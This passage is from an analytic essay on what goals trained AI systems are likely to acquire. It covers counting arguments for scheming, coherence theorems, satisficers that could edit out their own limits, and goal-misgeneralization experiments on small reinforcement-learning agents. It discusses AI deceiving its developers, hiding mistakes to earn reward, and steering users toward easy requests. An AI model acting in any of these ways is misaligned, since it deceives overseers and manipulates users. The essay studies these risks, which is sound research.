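The closest link between networks and program length is a theorem by Musat. It concerns weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's parameters during training, in networks that run the same layer repeatedly. If a function's shortest program is K bits long, the smallest total weight that can compute the function grows like K divided by log₂ K. If this formula already held at modest sizes, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need at least about 50,000 non-zero parameters of the smallest allowed size.

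That result describes the best possible network, which training may never find. Musat's preliminary work suggests that common ways of spreading probability over parameters do not reproduce the universal prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open whether networks favour all short programs. Musat also mentions a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure a program's length given access to all the information that already exists. This comes close to formalising the pointer idea, and it seems a better measure for goals because a language model acquires its concepts before it is trained to act as an agent.

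None of this work measured goals. The experiments mostly tested how networks classify simple inputs, such as strings of bits or small images. An AI agent's goal is only one part of the function it computes, alongside its knowledge and its methods of planning.

There is also less reason to expect a preference for simplicity to help with goals. Mingard and colleagues note that this preference improves learning when the data have a simple structure, and probably harms it when the data are closer to random. It helps because the world often has that kind of simple structure. Carlsmith observes that a goal has no truth about the world to match, unless some form of moral realism is correct. A network could still be biased toward simple goals as a side effect of how it handles everything else, but that would need its own evidence.

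### The counting argument

Training could also produce unintended goals because there are so many of them. Carlsmith makes this argument about scheming, his term for deceptive alignment as a way to gain power. Almost any long-term goal might give an AI reason to scheme, whereas the goals that make an AI behave well without scheming are fairly specific. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward. If training picked at random among the AIs that earn high reward, it would almost certainly produce a schemer.

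Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument in this strict form, because training is not a random draw. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories make cars. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the options, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps only help if something makes training select against scheming. The main possibility he offers is that scheming requires extra reasoning, which could lower an AI's performance.

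He is persuaded by a looser version of the argument. He thinks so many goals could lead to scheming that, without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than human and produced by standard training methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so nearly all the functions that fit the training data are useless on new problems. But the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained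 networks that fit their training data perfectly and do no better than chance on new examples, but ordinary training doesn't find such networks.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. They think the looser argument also relies on this rule. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

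Hubinger replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody should count programs, not functions. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Countless programs draw that line, because a short program leaves the rest of the memory free to contain anything. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the learner will find the line, even though countless other functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

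This answers the parody well, but it makes the original argument harder to make. Showing that unintended goals are likely now requires estimating how many parameter settings correspond to each goal, which nobody knows how to do. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks and that many of his assumptions could be wrong.

Carlsmith replied that expecting networks to memorize was reasonable before anyone had tried them. The networks' success shows that training favours some kinds of network over others, but schemers might be one of the favoured kinds. Another commenter disputed Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalizing the way people want. When a network generalizes badly, developers change the data and retrain it, so the good results partly reflect the developers' skill at predicting what networks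 will do.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate place for a goal, where one could count the possible goals. They describe a hospital system that proposes many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it had more plans to choose from, it would pick ones that exploit flaws in its scoring, such as a plan in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not become ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. The example shows that an internal score need not act as a goal for the whole system. It is weaker evidence about an AI that plans flexibly towards distant outcomes, as people sometimes do.

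*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about circles. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether "random" applies to the chord's ends, its distance from the centre, or its midpoint. There is no agreed way to choose a goal at random either.

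One reader of the essay replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method. The author answered that most possible animals at least as clever as a mouse would have no legs, yet evolution gives legs to many. A property that is rare among possibilities can become common in practice if something selects for it, so the details of training matter more than how many possible goals are friendly.

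### Whether counting favours counts

Unintended goals could outnumber intended ones even if few of them were additive counts. If each possible goal is equally probable, structured preferences are more likely than counts. The earlier network with 2²⁰ concepts could have 2²⁰ goals of the form "as much X as possible", but 2⁴⁰ of the form "X and Y together, each worthless without the other", which is about a million times as many.

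A simplicity prior cancels the advantage two-part goals have from being more numerous, because each needs a second 20-bit address, which makes it about a million times less probable. Which kind of goal is more likely then depends on how many bits the rule for combining things takes. Counts are eight times as likely as two-part goals if "both together" takes three bits more than "add up", and one-eighth as likely if it takes three bits fewer. Nobody has measured this difference for any network.

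A goal that refers to a single concept can also have structure. "What people would approve of" is a single concept in the example, but what people approve of depends on many things that interact. A network that already has the concept can use it in a goal without encoding that structure again. This weakens the link between simple goals and simple contents, at least while an AI still thinks in concepts it learned from people. Ngo could reply that a superintelligence would replace those concepts with better ones, perhaps closer to physics.

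The same arithmetic applies to how many resources an AI wants. For any kind of object, there is one goal of making as many as possible and a million goals of making a particular number between one and a million. A simplicity prior gives each of those million goals less weight, because specifying the number takes extra bits. This cancels out the effect of there being more of them, which would suggest that almost every AI is easily satisfied if all the goals were weighted equally. Which kind of goal is more likely then depends on how many bits it takes to specify that the AI should stop at a given number.

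The version that comes closest to predicting a squiggle maximizer ignores numbers and assumes that training selects very strongly for the simplest goal. In Carlsmith's example, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to "maximize hydrogen", even if hydrogen had never mattered in its training. He is sceptical, and notes that stories about scheming usually feature goals with some link to training, such as getting gold things for all time. If whatever mattered in training becomes simpler for the network to pursue, the intended goal and the reward itself would become simpler too, because they mattered most.

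## What rational choice and reflection imply about a goal's shape

Another way to predict an AI's goals is to ask which ones could survive good reasoning. A very capable AI would presumably notice and correct choices that worked against one another. Some people argue that this alone would turn it into an expected utility maximizer that wants the whole world. Ngo has a related worry that an AI reflecting on its many values would merge them into one.

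### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list the conditions, which theorists call axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two gambles, and may rank them as equal.
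- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: its preferences vary continuously with the probabilities.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

The theorem derives utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose an agent thinks ten paperclips are better than none, and a hundred are at least as good as ten. Let the utility of no paperclips be 0 and that of a hundred be 1. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between ten paperclips for certain and a gamble that gives a hundred with probability p and none otherwise. The utility of ten paperclips is then p.

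The theorem does not determine p, which can differ between agents that all satisfy the axioms. The value is 0.1 for an agent that counts paperclips, about 0.52 for one with the logarithmic goal U = ln(1 + n), and 1 for one that wants ten paperclips and no more.

The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. An outcome could be the state of the world at the end of the year, or a whole history that includes everything the agent did. An agent could assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it never lies and 0 to all others. It would be an expected utility maximizer, and it could get the highest possible utility by saying nothing.

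One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a discussion of how utility functions enter AI safety, looked for a rule that would admit only reasonable ones. Requiring them to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring them to concern only states of the world would also exclude human values, because people care about whole histories and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that a human could understand them wouldn't help either, since an AI that extrapolated the values of an octopus might have quite alien ones.

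### Money pumps

The case for expecting advanced AI to satisfy the axioms relies mostly on money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. An overview by the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If they pay a penny for each swap, they can trade the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, ending up with the same fruit and three pennies less. Coherence arguments like this one suggest that an agent must follow the axioms to avoid such losses.

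Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds money-pump arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks AI safety researchers have overstated the significance of these arguments. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he says that researchers often cite theorems supposed to show that any agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available one, but that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes these axioms, and the money-pump arguments for them depend on further assumptions that may be false.

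Completeness is the main point of dispute. Suppose an agent owns a painting and has no preference between it and a violin, or between the violin and a scratched copy of the painting, but prefers the unscratched painting to the scratched one. A trader could swap the painting for the violin, and then the violin for the scratched painting, leaving the agent worse off. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the unscratched painting in the first trade, so it refuses the scratched one and keeps the violin.

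One critic replied that an agent with this rule acts as if it had come to prefer the violin to the scratched painting, which would make its preferences more complete. That seems right after the first trade, but the preference the agent appears to acquire depends on which trade it got first, so the money pump doesn't show that it had a hidden utility function all along.

Independence is also in doubt. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argued that a trader can exploit violations of it only if the stated probabilities are correct. The commenter compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in the 1990s after trusting its statistical models. Another commenter answered that some probabilities, such as those of well-tested coins, are certain enough for a trader to rely on.

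### From coherence to a goal

Even an AI that satisfied every axiom of rational choice would not need to have an alarming goal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated this with a robot that only twitches. If its utility function assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does at each moment and 0 to anything else it might have done, the robot is a perfect expected utility maximizer, but it won't gather resources or resist anyone who unplugs it.

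*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this but defends a more useful version of the claim. Every object in the universe maximizes a utility function of Shah's kind, so knowing this about the robot does not help anyone predict what it will do. But if it is a good idea to model an agent as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will at least look goal-directed to whoever is using the model. The distinction is sensible, though it means people have to observe the agent before they know whether the model is useful.

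Yudkowsky's defence is that training rewards results in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning environment scores an agent on what happens later, so an agent that goes round in circles gets a low score and training changes it. This is a good reason to expect AIs to care about outcomes, but it comes from how people train AIs, not from the axioms. Similarly, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) starts with values over the state of the world at some final time, so it assumes the part that Shah says needs an argument.

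An agent that cares about its conduct can also be useful, unlike the twitching robot. Imagine a trading program that makes as much money as it can by any means. A second program gets a utility of 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal and for making no trade when it isn't. The second program is also an expected utility maximizer, and it earns nearly as much unless most of the profit came from illegal trades. Similarly, chess programs play far better than any human while considering only legal moves.

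The second program may be harder to train than the first. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of each day, but courts can take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers also need to recognize bad conduct, which becomes harder as AIs get better at deception. Whether AIs care about outcomes alone therefore depends on how hard feedback is to get and how good it is, which the theorem doesn't cover.

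AI Impacts still expects some pressure towards coherence. An AI with inconsistent preferences wastes effort, and may fix them if it can detect the inconsistency, cares enough about the losses, and is able to change itself. The pressure could be so weak that it often makes no difference. When it does change the AI's preferences, AI Impacts expects the new ones to resemble the old. For example, an AI that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a number in that range, such as twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal.

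If that is right, becoming more coherent mostly preserves the shape of a goal. The creature could value each additional red ball less than the last and still be coherent, as long as it did so consistently.

### Goals with no upper limit

Rational choice theory does have trouble with one kind of goal, a utility function with no upper limit. Garrabrant objected to an early version of Ngo's argument because its squiggle maximizer had such a function. The St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about gambling, illustrates the problem.

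Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The agent gets 2 paperclips if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number of paperclips is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. An agent whose utility equals its number of paperclips (U = n) would therefore give up a billion paperclips to play once, even though its chance of winning at least a billion is about one in 537 million.

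Suppose the agent takes the gamble and wins eight paperclips. It would rather give them back and play again, and the same would be true of any other prize. So the agent prefers the gamble to every prize it could win.

The problem gets worse if a second game pays one more paperclip than the first however the coin lands. The agent should clearly prefer the second game, but both have infinite expected utility, so the formula cannot rank one above the other.

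The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this contradiction because it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes the same restriction. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that also covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and the utility functions it produces always have an upper limit. An agent with an unbounded goal might avoid the paradox by assigning low enough probabilities to enormous prizes, but those probabilities would have to be justified.

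A limit on the number of paperclips also solves the problem. If there is only enough matter for 2²⁰⁰ of them, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, each of the first 200 terms still adds 1 to the expected number, and all the later terms together add 1 more. The game is then worth 201 paperclips, so an agent that would have given up any number of paperclips to play without the limit would not give up 202.

This is why Ngo stopped describing the simplest goals as unbounded and called them broadly scoped instead. If the goal is to have as many squiggles as possible in our lightcone, utility has an upper limit because only a limited number of squiggles could exist there. This removes the paradox but barely changes how much the agent wants. Each squiggle still adds the same amount of utility until the lightcone is full, so an agent with a bounded utility function can still want every galaxy it can reach.

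Diminishing returns may not restrain an agent either, if it cares about more than what it makes itself. The agent with U = ln(1 + n) preferred 40 units of matter for certain to a half chance of 100. Suppose n now counts every paperclip in the universe, and a trillion already exist. The utility curve is almost a straight line from a trillion to a trillion plus 100, so the agent values the gamble at almost exactly 50 paperclips and takes it. Predicting how such an agent will gamble therefore requires knowing how much of what it values already exists.

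### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his work as part of a long line of research on how people fall short of ideal rationality. People rarely have the time or ability to compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it.

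Satisficing in this sense is a way of coping with limited time and computing power, and it need not reflect modest desires. A seller who got ten acceptable offers in the first hour would sensibly ask for more, and an AI that could compare millions of plans in a second would have less reason than a person to stop at the first good one. The satisficers in discussions of AI safety are different because their threshold stays fixed even when they could easily do better.

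A satisficer with a fixed threshold can still choose an extreme plan. It has no reason to search for anything better than a plan that meets the threshold, which makes it seem safer than a maximizer, but it also has no reason to reject a plan for being excessive. Suppose it accepts any plan with an expected output of at least a thousand paperclips. It could run a small workshop that makes 1,200, or it could build a paperclip maximizer and put it in charge, with an expected output of perhaps 10³⁰. Both plans meet the threshold, so it picks whichever it considers first.

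The second plan might be easy to find. If the satisficer can edit its own code, deleting the line containing the threshold could be a shorter plan than setting up a workshop. A higher threshold makes matters worse by ruling out more of the modest plans. If the satisficer needs an expected output of a trillion paperclips, handing control to a maximizer may be one of the few plans left.

A satisficer is indifferent between the two plans, so it doesn't prefer to become a maximizer, and a designer could make it consider ordinary plans first. But its moderation is unstable, because nothing in how it chooses protects that moderation from being removed.

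An upper limit would help. If a designer told the agent to accept only plans with an expected output between one and two thousand paperclips, it would reject a maximizer's plan to make 10³⁰. But it could still accept a plan to make 1,500 and then take over the surrounding country to keep them safe.

### Guarding one house

A maximizer with a satiable goal can keep acting to make success more certain, like an agent that makes a second batch of paperclips in case it loses the first. Suppose an AI wants one particular house to stand for a century, so its utility is 1 if the house survives and 0 if not. With no protection, the house has a 1% chance of being destroyed. Each guard the AI posts halves the remaining risk, so the first guard raises expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995, and the tenth adds about 0.00001. If posting guards sacrifices nothing the AI cares about, it will keep posting them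 for as long as it can.

Now suppose each guard also reduces the AI's utility by a fixed amount, perhaps because it dislikes effort or has another use for the guard. The AI stops when the next guard would add less safety than it costs. The number it posts depends on the cost, and also on how quickly the risk falls:

| Risk to the house with n guards | Guards posted if each costs one millionth | Guards posted if each costs one trillionth |
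|---|---|---|
| 1% × ½ⁿ (each guard halves it) | 13 | 33 |
| 1% ÷ (1 + n) | 99 | 99,999 |

If each guard halves the risk, even a tiny cost per guard stops the AI after a few dozen. If the risk falls more slowly, a cost a million times smaller makes the AI want about a thousand times as many guards. The AI might also believe in dangers that only vast protection could reduce, such as an asteroid or a rival AI, and then a tiny cost would restrain it much less.

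The AI also has to care about the cost. An AI that cares only about the house does not mind spending its last penny on guards, because it has no other use for the penny. Adding a second goal, such as a slight preference for leaving things alone, could therefore make a big difference to how much it takes.

Taking resources from other people can be risky even for an AI that cares only about the house, because they may fight back. Suppose the house is already 99.99% safe. Seizing the city would make it 99.9999% safe if the attempt succeeded, but there is a 1% chance that the attempt fails and the house burns down. The overall chance of keeping the house would then fall to about 99%. The AI leaves the city alone because even a small risk of losing the house outweighs a gain of 0.01 percentage points. It loses this reason for restraint if it becomes powerful enough to seize the city without risk.

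A time limit can also stop the accumulation. An AI that wants the house to stand until Friday gains nothing from a guard who arrives on Saturday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe many existing systems as having local, time-limited goals, which give them no incentive to keep running after the time is up.

### How many values could become one

Becoming more coherent mostly makes an agent's existing goals consistent with each other, but reflection might replace them. Ngo defines value systematization as an agent learning to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. He compares it to how physicists still use Newton's laws but now understand them as an approximation to general relativity, which also covers cases that Newton's laws get wrong.

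His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Someone might at first believe that lying, breaking promises and cruelty are wrong. These beliefs can conflict, as when a lie would spare a dying person pain. The principle of maximizing welfare settles that case and all the others like it. It also seems to explain the old beliefs, since honesty and kept promises usually make people better off.

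But the old beliefs no longer matter in themselves. Honesty, for example, is now valuable only as a means to welfare, so a person who once refused to lie will lie whenever they expect better results. They behave as before on most days but very differently in unusual situations.

Ngo distinguishes three kinds of utilitarian by how far they simplify their values. Some define welfare with a list of things that are good for people, so they still have many complicated values. Others define it as getting what you want, which needs no list but counts a seemingly pointless wish as much as a profound one. Hedonic utilitarians care only about pleasure, and the most extreme of them talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. This goal is an additive count of very small things, and people arrived at it from ordinary moral beliefs.

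Similarly, an AI could learn during training to finish its tasks, please its users and hide its mistakes, all of which tend to earn reward. If it then looked for a principle behind these habits, it might conclude that it really wants high reward. Ngo doubts that it would settle on that goal, because "high reward" has no clear meaning once training is over, and further reflection would favour a goal that makes sense in every setting.

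A preference for simplicity can also make values narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that wants to acquire resources and is then trained for a long time with money as the only resource. The goal of acquiring money would earn just as much reward, and if that goal is simpler to represent, the broader one might disappear. He calls this value concretization.

### Reasons for values to stay separate

Most people who think hard about their values do not become utilitarians, let alone utilitarians who want to fill the universe with hedonium (matter optimized for pleasure). Ngo acknowledges that people systematize their morals much more than their other preferences, and rarely feel the need for a theory of which foods they like. He also expects early advanced AIs to be less inclined to simplify than people, because human brains face tighter limits on size and data.

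The urge to systematize may be partly a habit that some cultures teach. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt read people stories about offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as a family eating its dog, and asked whether the acts were wrong and why. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily gave reasons, usually based on harm. Working-class adults outside a nearby McDonald's often just stared at him, as if the answer were too obvious to need explaining. For one of the most offensive stories, the students were the only one of twelve groups in which a majority found the act permissible. An AI trained on educated people's writing could pick up their habit, but it would then systematize because of its training data and not because of intelligence as such.

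Experience can also make a person's judgements more complicated. Beginners at chess learn a fixed value for each piece and add them up. The chess player Josh Waitzkin describes how improving players learn that rooks work better with bishops than with knights, while a queen tends to do better with a knight. Eventually, each piece's value depends entirely on the rest of the position, so a simple count has become a structured judgement. The comparison with goals is limited, because the pieces are only means to winning, and that aim stays simple throughout. But it shows that a mind can resolve conflicts between its rules by learning exceptions instead of finding one principle.

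Ngo answers that a mind with many separate values struggles to make decisions in new situations, so his coalition of bargaining goals includes one that pushes toward simplicity.

Bargaining can give a very different result from adding up scores. Suppose an AI has 100 units of matter and two values, one for art and one for squiggles. Each unit of art scores one point and each unit of squiggles scores two. If the AI maximizes total points, it makes only squiggles. If the two values bargain instead, a standard solution is the division that maximizes the product of their scores. That division is 50 units each, even though squiggles score twice as much per unit.

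So a coalition can preserve values that would be lost if the AI maximized a simple sum. But with 200 units of matter, each value would get 100, so every extra unit still helps satisfy both. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence with a hundred desires would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, and a coalition of insatiable values fits that description. Ngo adds that bargaining might leave some values with almost no power, so an AI with one kind value among many might still treat people badly.

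Values might also stay tied to their contexts, so that an AI wants correct code while it is programming and a fair summary while it is summarizing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that such an AI can still have a single goal that covers all its tasks. If an assistant expects 10 points for an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and cares about its total over all requests, it has an incentive to talk users into asking for easy things.

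Their remedy uses the gaps in preference that Thornley defends. The assistant would rank any two ways of handling the same series of requests, but would have no preference between one series and another. It would therefore try to do each task well but have no reason to steer its users toward particular requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into an AI at scale.

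## Experiments on small reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can also train an agent and see which goal it ends up with. Most of these experiments use simple video games and networks with a few million parameters. Agents this small cannot reflect on their goals, but researchers can train hundreds of them, changing one thing at a time, and record every choice they make.

### Training where two goals agree

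In each experiment, the researchers pick an intended goal and a second goal that leads to the same behaviour in all or nearly all of the training levels. After training, they put the agent in levels where the two goals require different actions. If the agent still plays skilfully but pursues the second goal, this is goal misgeneralization. If it gets stuck or wanders, it has only failed to cope with a new level, which is little evidence about its goal.

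Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent avoided enemies and obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

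Even "run right" describes only part of that agent. One part of its network, the actor, chooses the moves, while another, the critic, estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop there.

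The same team trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Training had not favoured either feature, so the preference must have come from something about the network or the images.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had set up on purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though its input included its own recent reward, which it could have used to detect the problem.

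These goals don't show whether an agent wants as many of something as possible, because the agent can reach the end of a level or a yellow gem only once before the level is over. To find out, researchers need a game in which it can collect several of the same thing.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues' game Keys and Chests comes closest to showing an agent that learned a simple count as its goal. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only thing that earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

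In the test levels, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The detours slightly lowered its score, because the training method gives later rewards less weight. The researchers describe its goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because picking up keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

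Training allowed this because keys were always scarce. With k keys and c chests, the agent can open min(k, c) chests, the smaller of the two numbers. In training this was always k, so each extra key let the agent open one more chest. In the test levels, extra keys are useless once the agent has one for every chest. The true value of keys therefore has the same shape as the satiable goal U = min(n, 10), but training covered only the part that rises in a straight line, and the agent behaved as if that rise continued.

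In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. Under ordinary training, the agents kept collecting too many keys when fewer than about 10% of the training levels had more keys than chests, and did much better above that share. So this kind of network can learn that keys stop being useful, as long as training includes enough levels where they do.

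The researchers propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret in levels with few chests, so it keeps being trained on those levels. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, the strongest version of this method worked even if only one in 100,000 of the original training levels had spare keys. When it had to estimate the best score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training, because the agents rarely did well enough by chance in those levels to show what score was possible.

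Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest a formula for the unintended goal, in which each key is worth 1 − η and each chest η, for some η between 0 and 1. This is an additive count of two kinds of object, like the earlier example with paperclips and staples. But they did not fit the formula to the agents' behaviour. They measured the average number of keys the agents were carrying, which shows that the agents collected too many keys but not how much they valued each additional one.

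Two other games illustrate how much an agent's learned behavior depends on the situations that training covers. In one, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples for points and let it pick up shields against monsters. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent kept picking up useless shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, though it could have favored shields even more strongly. Agents trained on games of 100 steps encountered monster-free stretches in training and picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

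In the other game, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. It first learned to chop so well that it wiped out the trees in most copies of its world, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when there were seven or more trees. This final behaviour fits both a structured preference, since whether the agent chops a tree depends on how many others there are, and a simple desire to chop as many trees as possible in the long run.

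### A count or a habit

The agent in Keys and Chests may value each additional key as much as the one before. Or it may only have a habit of walking to any key it can see, which worked well when keys were scarce. Either would lead it to collect every key in the maze.

The agent opened chests, which counts against a simple desire to own keys. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted to hold as many keys as possible would never do it. At most, this agent valued picking up keys, or it valued chests as well.

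In the top right corner of the screen, the game also displays the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. This looks more like attraction to the sight of a key than an interest in the total, but it isn't decisive, because an agent that wanted more keys could mistake the pictures for real ones. The agent has no memory and chooses each move from a single image, so the display is its only source of information about how many keys it has.

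Two further tests would help to tell the explanations apart. The first gives the agent a large stock of keys and checks whether it still makes a long detour for another. The second has a fork with no way back, where one path leads to a single key three steps away and the other to five keys six steps away. Suppose there are three chests and the agent reaches the fork with no keys:

| What drives the agent | Long detour when it already has many keys | Choice at the fork |
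|---|---|---|
| Every key picked up is worth the same | as willing as with none | five keys |
| Each further key is worth less | less willing | five keys |
| It wants one key per chest | unwilling | five keys |
| It walks to the nearest key | as willing as with none | one key |

The detour test would distinguish the three goals with different returns from one another, and the fork would distinguish all of them from the habit. Langosco and colleagues ran neither test, so calling the agent's behaviour a learned count goes beyond their evidence.

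The results could also be hard to interpret. An agent that had only seen a few keys might stop because it failed to recognize a display of twenty. And since training never rewarded one of these goals over another, the agent might not consistently fit any row of the table.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simpler choice far more systematically. They trained agents to reach an object in a small maze, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, with one agent for each of the twelve combinations of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

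Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents in the main analysis had seen only one object at a time, so training never required them to choose consistently between two. An agent's preferences might have been circular, like the earlier ones for apples, pears and quinces. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If two objects have scores V₁ and V₂, the predicted probability of choosing the first is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(V₁ − V₂)/400)). Equal scores give an even split, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one.

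Under this scoring system, the odds multiply. If an agent chooses crosses over rings at three to one, and rings over diamonds at two to one, it should choose crosses over diamonds at six to one. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds, and diamonds over crosses.

The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, their predictions of which object an agent would choose more often were correct in 89.73% of cases. This is the average across a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

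These agents had mostly coherent preferences, even though no trader had ever exploited them and they could not have noticed an inconsistency. There may be a simple explanation. If each object attracts an agent with a certain strength and the agent chooses the stronger attraction, its preferences can't be circular, because strengths can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

### How earlier training shapes later values

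The scores showed that agents valued features such as being red or being a cross, and pursued new objects that shared those features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The balance between shape and colour varied by object. An agent trained on a red cross valued crosses more than red things, but one trained on a red diamond valued red things more than diamonds.

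Values from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though the second stage had rewarded neither.

When the two stages shared a feature, the old value interfered with learning the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a sound later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food.

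Brown and Young built a mathematical model of this. In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and every feature's value starts at zero. Training on an object raises the values of its two features equally until they add up to 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
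| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, red already contributes 0.5 to the value of a red cross. Red and cross share the remaining 0.5 equally, so the cross ends up with 0.25, half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its 0.5 because nothing in the second stage affects it. In this version the agent would prefer a red diamond, worth 1.25, to the red cross it was trained on last, worth 1.

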